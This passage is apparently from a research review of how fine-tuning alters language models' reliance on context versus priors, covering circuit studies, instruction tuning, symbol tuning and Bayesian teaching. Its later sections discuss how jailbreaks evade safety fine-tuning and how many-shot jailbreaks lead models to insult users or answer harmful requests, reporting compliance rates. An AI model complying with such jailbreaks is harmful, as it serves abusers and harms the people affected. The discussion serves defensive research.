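Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero, so the original circuit clearly survived tuning.

The circuit finds the right object by its position in the list. Some heads determine that position, others carry it to the end of the prompt, and a last group, the value fetchers, uses it to attend to the object and copy it. Prakash and colleagues checked this by patching the position heads' activity from one prompt into another. When the first prompt's answer was the third object in its list, the model tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list. These groups of heads had the same roles in all four models.

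Prakash and colleagues then patched the value fetchers' output from Goat or FLoat into the base model, which reached the tuned model's full accuracy. Patching the heads that carry the position also helped substantially. They conclude that tuning improved how the circuit handles positional information. But the value fetchers' output also reflects every improvement earlier in the network, so the patching doesn't show that tuning changed the value fetchers themselves.

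A preference for particular answers can't explain the gain, because the objects and box labels vary from prompt to prompt. The tuned models must have become better at using the context. The prior-only account could still explain this if tuning made a latent concept more probable, such as text that reports the contents of boxes carefully rather than naming any recently mentioned object.

One result in the paper's appendix fits that reply rather well. When Prakash and colleagues kept only the 175 heads of Goat's circuit active in the *base* model, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, about two thirds of the way to Goat's, without any change to its weights. Evidently, the base model could track the boxes better than its answers showed, and other heads were lowering its accuracy. They suspect that some of these heads make the model less likely to choose the correct object.

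The appendix also shows that whether the circuit counts as "preserved" depends on the measure. Goat's 175-head circuit includes 54 of the base circuit's 72 heads, so most of the base circuit survived, but most of Goat's circuit is new. Dividing the 54 shared heads by the total number of distinct heads in the two circuits gives an overlap of 0.28, which is below the 0.3 threshold Pandere and colleagues set for calling a knowledge-conflict circuit replaced. That comparison is a little unfair, since circuits of 72 and 175 heads can't overlap by more than 0.41.

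The base model could already do this task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that this is why tuning seemed only to enhance what the model already had. They chose arithmetic problems that the base model mostly got wrong. The table shows Pythia-1.4B's accuracy before and after tuning with LoRA.

| Problems | Before | After |
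|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiples | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 98.6% |

At each of several checkpoints during tuning, the circuit was the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effects. These edges reproduced most of the model's output throughout, even before tuning. But the output before tuning was mostly wrong, so the base model's circuit largely produces wrong answers.

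The circuit's edges changed two to three times as fast as its nodes, relative to the initial number of each. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, while the earliest layers barely changed. The pattern also held in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and when training updated all the weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between existing components.

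Part of that difference comes from the measure itself. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so a head could lose nine of its ten connections and still count as unchanged. The cut-off can also exaggerate how much the edges change, because an edge that falls just below the top 5% counts as deleted even if it is nearly as strong as before. Pandere and colleagues also found edges less stable than heads in the knowledge-conflict circuit, but the full ranking of edges by importance still correlated at about 0.7 between base and instruct models.

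Overlap figures for edges also need a baseline. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits for two different tasks, one involving addition or subtraction and the other multiplication or division, and found that they shared 51 of their top 100 edges. That is an overlap of 0.34 by the measure Pandere and colleagues use. Pandere and colleagues found an overlap of 0.39 between the base and instruct versions of Qwen on a single task. The comparison is rough because the models and the numbers of edges differ, but it suggests that 0.39 is much weaker evidence of a preserved circuit than it first appears.

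A training experiment gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when five randomly chosen layers got the extra weights. (The selected layers also had a higher learning rate than the rest, which may account for some of the gain.)

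A change of prior probably doesn't explain the arithmetic results. The prompts already made the task clear. A linear-function problem gave the formula and three correct values before asking for the fourth, and Pythia still got only 32% right. It seems to have lacked the ability to do the task, so tuning must have changed the likelihoods or the way the network combines the numbers in the prompt. The contrast with entity tracking matches the finding from compiled toy models that tuning reuses an ability mainly when the network already has a useful one.

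### How models read instructions

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used Llama 7B and Vicuna to test whether instruction tuning makes a model's answers depend more on the words that state the task. They estimated how much removing each prompt word would lower the probability of each answer word. A prompt word got a high score if it influenced many words of the answer. They also labelled whether each of Vicuna's answers followed the instruction. The table shows the average score of the instruction words on three sets of prompts.

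| Prompts | Llama | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction not followed | Vicuna, instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

Instruction words had more influence in Vicuna on all three sets. But each model was scored on its own answers, and the score depends heavily on whether the answer follows the instruction, as the last two columns show. On two of the three sets, Llama's average is close to Vicuna's average for answers that don't follow the instruction. If Llama follows instructions less often, it would score lower even if both models weighed the instruction words in the same way. A higher prior on helpful answers would make Vicuna follow instructions more often. Scoring the same answer with both models would avoid this problem.

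Wu and colleagues also examined the attention heads' weights, which don't depend on any answer. They listed the word pairs that each head links most strongly, and counted how many heads gained or lost pairs involving 45 instruction verbs, such as "write" and "classify". In Llama's first eight layers, 66% of the heads that changed for a given instruction verb gained pairs, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs. Between Mistral 7B and its instruct version, the figures were 69% for instruction verbs and 53% for ordinary verbs. The difference was not statistically significant in later layers of either model. These results suggest that tuning altered how the early layers process instructions, though Wu and colleagues did not patch the heads to test whether the new pairs affect the output.

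*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) gave every model the same ordinary sentences, with and without instructions attached, and measured how much the instructions changed each model's attention. They changed the base Llama's attention, especially in the earlier layers. In the deeper layers, the effect shrank in Llama but grew in the tuned versions, Vicuna and Alpaca. So the sensitivity to instructions predates tuning, and tuning extends it to layers closer to the output. However, a change in attention does not necessarily change the model's answer.

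Tuned models don't necessarily use all context more. In the needle-in-a-haystack tests, most tuned models became worse at retrieving a fact from the user's text when the chat template was present. Tuning may well increase the weight a model gives to instructions while reducing the weight it gives to other text. If so, no single evidence rate describes the model.

Worked examples seem to be another separate case. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the heads that infer a task from examples with those that infer it from an instruction. They used function vectors, which summarise a task as one list of numbers. To build a function vector from examples, they shuffled the examples' labels and found the 20 heads whose usual activity on the task did most to restore the right answer. They then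 added up those heads' average outputs. Adding this vector to the model's activity on a bare question can make it perform the task. They built vectors from instructions in a similar way.

Across about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the models used mostly different attention heads for prompts with instructions and prompts with examples. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and instruct versions. The heads used only for instructions changed more. They were several layers deeper than the heads for examples in the base models, but at about the same depth in the instruct models.

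Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training does not appear to adapt the heads for examples. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured how much those heads overlap with the instruction heads and how similar the two groups' activity is. They also built the vectors from a fixed number of examples, so the result can't show whether each further example still counts for as much. They leave open whether the instruction heads have anything in common with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time.

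They then added the tuned models' instruction vectors to the base models. In three of the base models, accuracy without examples rose almost to the tuned model's level, while the Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing. Adding a fixed vector for a task resembles the steering used by Bigelow and colleagues, since it favours the task whatever the prompt contains. Where adding the vector works, the base model can already perform the task but lacks a reliable way to get from the instruction to the vector. Tuning seems to supply that step. In four successive versions of OLMo 2 7B, the vectors worked better after SFT and better again after DPO, while the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

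This looks like a change in how the model uses instructions, but a changed prior could explain part of it. If fine-tuning made the model expect text in which instructions are carried out, every instruction would become more effective at once. Separating the two explanations would require varying how clearly the prompt signals that the next line will obey the instruction.

### A safety change that depends on the prompt

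In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) directly examined what training adds to the weights. They trained small networks on an artificial language in which each prompt combines an operation with some content. Whether a prompt is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is dangerous but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. They then used SFT, DPO or unlearning (which also lowers the probability of unsafe answers) to teach the networks to give a fixed refusal to unsafe prompts.

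Suppose a is the list of numbers that enters an MLP layer, W is the layer's weight matrix before safety training, and ΔW is what safety training adds to it. The layer then computes

W × a + ΔW × a

The added term, ΔW × a, varies with the prompt because a does, whereas a steering vector is the same for every prompt. Jain and colleagues found that the term was close to zero for safe prompts and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed in directions that W hardly uses, so it moved the unsafe prompts away from the safe ones and left two separate clusters of activity. They found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

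They call this a specialised transformation. The change in weights is small, but it clearly isn't a change of prior, because the push toward refusal depends on what the prompt asks. The algebra of reward training predicts the same dependence for a typical safety reward.

The push may also vary among unsafe prompts. After safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in activity across unsafe prompts, compared with 12% across safe ones. This suggests that unsafe prompts differ mainly in how far the layer pushes them. Jain and colleagues also strengthened the effect by adding a larger multiple of ΔW to the weights, which made the networks trained with SFT more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving their performance on safe prompts. Unlike stronger steering, which adds more of the same vector on every prompt, a larger multiple of ΔW gives more weight to the signs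 of harm in the prompt.

Another of their findings seems to imply a lower evidence rate. Safety training made the network's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe prompts and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. However, they measured the sensitivity of the top-ranked token. On unsafe prompts, training changed that token from an answer to a refusal, so the measurements before and after training concern different tokens. The sensitivity of the log odds of refusing versus answering would be more informative.

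The mechanism also suggests that jailbreaks can avoid the penalty that safety training puts on complying. In these networks, successful attacks produced activity much like that of safe prompts, so ΔW × a stayed small and so did the penalty. If safety training only lowered the prior on complying, an attack would instead need enough evidence to outweigh the penalty. Comparing the models before and after safety training on many-shot prompts could distinguish these accounts, because the gap in their log odds would close if the compliant examples made the layer's activity resemble its activity on safe prompts.

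### Same circuit, different use of evidence

These studies mostly ask which components matter, whereas the prior-only account is about how much the evidence moves the answer. Neither question settles the other. Suppose that a group of heads reads the evidence in the prompt, and that

log odds = b + k × e

where e is the strength of the evidence, k is the heads' gain (how strongly they affect the answer) and b covers everything that doesn't depend on the evidence. The following numbers are invented.

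| Case | e = 0 | e = 4 | e = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning (b = −3, k = 1) | −3 | +1 | +5 |
| Same heads, half the gain (b = −3, k = 0.5) | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| New component that always adds −4 (b = −7, k = 1) | −7 | −3 | +1 |

In the second row, the heads and their role are unchanged, so someone comparing circuits would probably conclude that tuning preserved the mechanism, even though the evidence rate has halved. In the third row, tuning has added a component that the base model lacked, so they might well conclude that tuning rewired the model. But that component contributes the same amount on every prompt, so only the prior has changed.

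Gain does change in practice. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger activity inside models after reinforcement learning. Whether that raises the evidence rate depends on which components become stronger. If components that favour the default answer strengthen as much as those that read the prompt, b and k grow together, which only sharpens the predictions.

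Researchers could test whether fine-tuning changed only the prior by patching between models while varying the evidence and measuring log odds. They would give both models the same prompts, with evidence ranging from none to a great deal, and copy the activity of the context-reading heads from the tuned model into the base model. If only the prior has changed, the patch should shift the log odds by the same amount at every level of evidence, or not at all if the change lies outside those heads. In the second row of the table, the patch would shift them by 0, −2 and −4.

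The rest of the change should then reduce to a constant. To test this, researchers would average the difference between the two models' activity over many prompts and add that fixed vector to the base model. If tuning changed only the prior, the base model should then match the tuned model's log odds on prompts left out of the average, and subtracting the vector from the tuned model should restore the base model's log odds. If the difference works only when researchers compute it afresh for each prompt, tuning has changed more than the prior.

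The test has practical difficulties. Some heads become active only when researchers disable others, so patching a few heads at a time can hide their effect. Networks also rescale their activity before the output layer, so a fixed vector may have less effect on some prompts than on others. The prior-only account concerns log odds, so a small mismatch in the activity wouldn't count against it.

The value fetchers in the entity-tracking circuit would almost certainly fail the fixed-vector test. Their output helped the base model because it identified the right object in each prompt, and an average over prompts would lose that information. Safety training in the artificial language would fail too, since a vector strong enough to make the network refuse unsafe prompts would also push it toward refusing safe ones. We don't yet know whether the knowledge-conflict circuit would pass, because Pandere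 and colleagues intervened on each model separately.

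## Training aimed at how a model responds to examples

In most of the experiments so far, any change in how a model used its context was a side effect of training for something else. Developers can also train for such a change directly, by choosing data on which a model does well only if it gives the examples in its prompt more weight than before, or less. Researchers have tried both, and in both cases some results are hard to explain by a change in the prior.

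### Flipped and meaningless labels

Work on strengthening models' use of examples grew out of a 2023 finding about ordinary instruction tuning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models labelled examples of simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and asked them to label a new case. In one version they flipped the labels, so that every positive sentence was labelled "negative". In another they replaced the labels with meaningless ones, "foo" and "bar".

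With flipped labels, the model has to decide whether the labels have their usual meanings or the opposite ones, and its prior strongly favours the usual meanings. With "foo" and "bar", neither way of assigning the labels is likelier in advance, so the log prior odds are about zero, and accuracy depends on how much the model learns from the examples and how well it can tell the sentences apart.

Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Tuning helped the models learn from examples with meaningless labels, most of all in the smallest model, where Flan-PaLM scored 9.6% higher than PaLM. But it made them worse at following flipped labels. When every label was flipped, PaLM gave the true answer as little as 31% of the time, so it mostly followed the examples. Flan-PaLM never gave the true answer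 less often than chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had strengthened both the ability to learn from labels and the reliance on what the label words mean, but had strengthened that reliance more.

On the log-odds scale, that would mean a higher evidence rate and a prior that had moved even further against the flipped meaning. The change in the prior is less well supported than the change in the rate, because the flipped-label test used a fixed number of examples and so couldn't distinguish a low prior from a low evidence rate. Tuning could instead have raised the rate for arbitrary labels and lowered it for familiar words. Flan-PaLM's training included prompts with worked examples, but their labels had their ordinary meanings, so the model could often ignore the examples and still answer correctly. Goyal and colleagues later traced the loss of context reliance to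 this kind of redundancy.

At least one instruction-tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, still followed flipped labels readily. Its accuracy dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Wei and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their comparison of base and tuned versions because they couldn't establish which base model each one came from.

All these models are now several generations old. Later work supports the finding that instruction-tuned models rely more on stored associations, since they usually follow false claims in a prompt less than their base models do. There is less support for the finding that they learn better from examples. In the comparisons that led to spectrum tuning, instruct models often predicted people's choices from examples less accurately than their base models. The training data may explain the difference, since Flan-PaLM was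 trained on prompts that included examples.

### Symbol tuning

If redundant examples teach a model to ignore examples, then training it on tasks it can't do without them should teach it to use them. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* by training Flan-PaLM on 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. Each training prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per class. Nothing else in the prompt indicated which symbol was correct, so the model could lower its loss only by working out the rule from the examples.

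They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with symbols that had not appeared in training and four examples per class. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Prompt contains | Flan-PaLM 8B | Flan-PaLM 62B | Flan-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and ordinary labels | 63.9% → 57.6% | 74.3% → 75.5% | 82.2% → 84.4% |
| Ordinary labels only | 61.6% → 54.3% | 70.0% → 70.8% | 77.4% → 78.8% |
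| Instructions and symbols | 42.4% → 58.2% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% |
| Symbols only | 44.2% → 52.8% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

The gains came mostly where the examples were needed. For the 62-billion-parameter model given instructions, the log odds of a correct answer rose by about 0.6 with symbols and by only 0.06 with ordinary labels, so the contrast doesn't depend on measuring accuracy in percentage points. The models also improved on tasks unlike those in the training data, such as inferring from four examples what a function does to a list of numbers. The gain there was 18.2% for the smallest model and 3.6% for the largest.

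Symbol tuning also improved performance with flipped labels, although the training contained none. The share of answers that followed the flipped labels rose by 26.5 to 34.0 points, depending on the size of the model. This increase shows less clearly than the results with symbols that examples had gained influence over the prior, because the instruct models had started far below chance and the symbol-tuned ones only reached about chance on average. A model that had stopped using the usual meaning of "positive", and had learned nothing from the examples, would also score at chance. Something like this may have happened in the smallest model, which got worse with ordinary labels. It can't fully explain the larger models' results, because they kept their accuracy with ordinary labels, and on a few datasets the symbol-tuned models followed the flipped labels more often than not.

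A defender of the prior-only account could say that Flan-PaLM already assigned some probability to texts in which arbitrary symbols follow a consistent rule, and that symbol tuning only raised that probability. With a higher prior, the model would need only a few examples to find the rule. The main results can't rule this out because they all use the same number of examples per class.

### Teaching a model to update

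In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task in which the correct amount of updating is known exactly. A model acts as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user chose. Each user has fixed preferences that the model never sees. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to apply Bayes' rule to all of them after every choice.

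They fine-tuned three instruct models in two ways. Oracle teaching trained the model to imitate an assistant that always recommends the flight the user will choose. Bayesian teaching trained it to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. To measure updating, they tested each model on 100 new sets of flights after every round. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

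| Model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant itself went from 58% to 81%. Before tuning, these small models learned almost nothing from four further choices. (Some larger models of the time did learn, with Llama 3 70B going from 45% to 58%.)

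The gains must have come from using the user's choices, because a better prior over preferences could not have produced them. For every user who prefers cheap flights, the set contains one with the opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the choices could pick the right flight little more than one time in three, whatever it expected users to be like. The tuned models also gave more weight to more informative choices. If two flights differ only in price, choosing between them reveals a lot about the user's attitude to price, whereas a choice between flights that differ in every respect reveals less about any one preference. The original Gemma showed no sensitivity to this difference, and the version with Bayesian teaching was considerably more sensitive than the oracle version.

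Extending the interaction from five rounds to 30 produced no meaningful improvement in the original models. If they could already adapt to a user but gave that behaviour too low a prior for it to appear within five rounds, more rounds should have helped. Base models without instruction tuning did no better, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to have suppressed an ability learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning on the Bayesian Assistant's answers works better than fine-tuning on the oracle's, even though the oracle is always right and the Assistant sometimes isn't. Qiu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the Bayesian signal itself, after testing two other explanations. Part of the reason may be that the oracle's answers are noisier training targets. In the first rounds, they depend on preferences that the prompt hasn't revealed, so two identical prompts can have different target answers.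 With enough data, these differences would average out, and the model would learn to give each flight the probability that the evidence supports. The Bayesian Assistant's answers depend only on what the prompt contains, so the model can learn the same thing from fewer examples.

The skill also transferred to tasks outside the training data. On hotel recommendations, Gemma's final accuracy was 37% originally, 53% after oracle teaching and 66% after Bayesian teaching. In a simulated web shop with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The exact Bayesian solution is hard to write down for this task, and a new prior about flights would not help a model choose products.

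The results with human users distinguish a good prior from good updating. When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the original models did well from the start, because people's preferences are fairly predictable and most prefer cheaper flights. But the original models did not improve as they saw more of a person's choices, while the tuned models did. People's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated, and the tuned models handled this better than the Bayesian Assistant.

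### What Bayesian teaching changed inside the network

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the same models, mainly Gemma 2 9B, to see whether they only imitate the Bayesian Assistant's answers or also represent the beliefs behind them. On held-out flights, the Bayesian-taught version agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time and the oracle version 69%, while the original model stayed near chance. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either tuned model, as Bayes' rule requires.

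They trained linear probes to predict the Bayesian Assistant's current beliefs about the user from the network's internal activity. The probes began to work in the middle layers of both tuned models, and they worked better after Bayesian teaching. They found no such signal in the original model. Tsvilodub and colleagues connect their results to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to express what it learned in pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with the result for the original model, which apparently had no belief to express, although a linear probe can miss information stored in another form.

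They then tested whether the networks used these beliefs. They averaged the internal activity over conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for low prices, and blended that average into the activity in other conversations. If a model acts on its belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the new belief favors a different flight. After Bayesian teaching, the model responded correctly 77% of the time, averaged equally over cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't. The oracle version scored 52%, about chance. Blending in the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs instead raised this only to 61%, so the oracle version also seems to be worse at acting on a belief.

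In the last test, Tsvilodub and colleagues used a probe to read the beliefs out of each network, replaced the final step of the process with an exact calculation of which flight those beliefs favoured, and compared the result with the Bayesian Assistant's choice.

| Gemma 2 9B | Model's own choice | Choice computed from its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teaching | 84% | 86% |
| Oracle teaching | 69% | 78% |

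After Bayesian teaching, the model turned its beliefs into choices almost as well as an exact calculation could. This is what the paper's title means by calling such models as Bayesian as their beliefs allow. The remaining errors come mostly from the beliefs, which only approximate the correct ones, though some of the shortfall may come from the probes. The oracle version had better beliefs than its recommendations showed.

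So a model can fall short of Bayes' rule because it infers too little from the evidence or because its answers underuse what it has inferred. A learning curve fitted to its answers would show a low evidence rate in either case.

### Training a model to hold its policy against examples

Ackerman and Panickssery instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist many-shot jailbreaks, using about 4,000 training items. Some contained dozens of examples of an assistant answering harmful requests or insulting the user, followed by an appropriate answer, and the loss covered only that final answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a small set of tasks that required continuing a number sequence, which they included to preserve in-context learning.

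They tested the model on held-out insults, with 100 prompts for each number of examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the answers were appropriate, and the log odds below come from its judgments.

| Examples in the prompt | Inappropriate answers, before | Log odds, before | Inappropriate answers, after | Log odds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −3.9 | 2% | −3.9 |
| 4 | 42% | −0.3 | 2% | −3.9 |
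| 48 | 96% | +3.2 | 0% | below −4.6 |

The two models have the same rate with no examples and separate as examples are added, which is the pattern expected from an evidence rate of zero. For a lower prior to explain the last row, its log-odds would have to be lower by nearly 8, and the rate with no examples would then have fallen from 2% to about one in 100,000. The judge still objected to 2 out of 100 answers given with no examples, but both verdicts could be mistakes, so the rates alone don't settle whether training changed the prior or the evidence rate.

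The probabilities are more informative. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the negative log probability of the unwanted answers as the number of examples rose from 0 to 48. For the insults, training changed the slope (on a logarithmic scale) from −0.013 to 0.001. A negative slope means that more examples make the insult more probable, so after training the examples no longer had that effect. Lowering the prior can flatten such a curve but can't remove its slope, because each example would still add as much to the log odds as before.

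On three sets of harmful requests, training reduced the share of inappropriate answers to the longest prompts from 44% to 2%, from 29% to 1% and from 21% to 4%. Training flattened the slopes on these sets too, though it didn't always eliminate them. On one set, Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate that the model would begin to answer inappropriately at about 256 examples, roughly four times what fits in its context window. This would mean that training lowered the evidence rate, but not to zero.

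The model could still learn from other examples. In the main test, it had to label each digit in a string of ones and zeros "odd" or "even", following a rule that it could infer only from the examples. The tuned and untuned models performed almost identically with anywhere from 1 to 64 examples. This test is somewhat narrow, since the training data also included short numerical puzzles. The tuned model scored nearly as well as the untuned one on a general conversation test (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85), and it refused fewer harmless requests. But judges preferred the untuned model's replies in long, ordinary conversations, so the training did have some side effects on style.

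This refutes the strongest form of the prior-only account, that fine-tuning cannot change how far each example moves a model. The training evidently changed the rate for one kind of example but not for another, which is more evidence that a model doesn't have a single evidence rate.

Training of this kind reveals much less about what ordinary fine-tuning does. Instruction data seldom include prompts in which dozens of examples point one way and the target answer goes the other, so the loss does not reward a flatter curve. In earlier experiments by Anil and colleagues, standard tuning shifted the intercept of these curves but left the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery think their result depended on training items in which the examples carried unfamiliar markers for who was speaking. They write that without those items, the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. If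 a flatter slope needs data this specific, ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce it.

### Did the model learn that the examples are not its own?

This result can still be described in Bayesian terms. Before the training, each example of an assistant misbehaving was evidence about what sort of assistant the model was. The training may have taught the model to consider another possibility, that someone else wrote the examples and they reveal nothing about how it should answer. A model that accepts this explanation can update perfectly on everything it reads without changing how it answers.

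To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are three latent concepts: an assistant that misbehaves, an assistant that behaves well, and a well-behaved assistant reading someone else's examples. The first and third predict the examples equally well, while the second gives each example a probability lower by a factor of e. The prior on the first stays at 5%, and only the split of the other 95% between the second and third changes.

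| Prior on "someone else's examples" | Misbehaves, 0 examples | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The curve in the last row is flat, although each concept predicts the examples exactly as it does in the first row. The evidence rate appears to have fallen to zero on a plot that distinguishes only misbehaving from behaving well, but when all three concepts are considered, the change is in the prior.

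As with recovery training, this rescues the prior-only account only if the model had already learned the third concept before the fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that the model took account of who was speaking even before fine-tuning. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the real markers of the assistant's turns with invented ones, the examples had much less effect on the untuned model. Inappropriate answers on one set of harmful requests fell from 44% to 1%. They caution that a small model may not have understood the new markers. They also added fixed vectors to the model's activations to signal whose words it was reading, but these either had too little effect or disrupted ordinary in-context learning. At least one of these attempts would probably have worked if the model already had a concept of authorship that only needed strengthening.

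Another experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery fits the idea that training built the concept. In this variant, they also computed the loss on some of the misbehaving assistant's messages, so the model learned to predict misbehaviour from that speaker while answering appropriately itself. This trains the third concept's likelihoods almost directly, and it flattened the slopes remarkably well. They dropped the method because the model might also have been learning to misbehave.

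The same reply is less convincing for Bayesian teaching. One could say that the training selected the concept "an assistant who adapts to the user", but that concept is a way of using evidence. If ways of using evidence count as latent concepts, any change in how a model uses context can be redescribed as a change of prior, and no experiment could count against the claim that fine-tuning changes only the prior.

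If the reply is right, misbehaviour on many-example prompts after partial training (the middle row of the table) should rise over the first few examples and then level off well below certainty, however many more follow. A lower evidence rate would instead delay the rise without lowering the ceiling. Testing this would require checkpoints saved during training and a context window much longer than the 8,192 tokens available to Ackerman and Panickssery.
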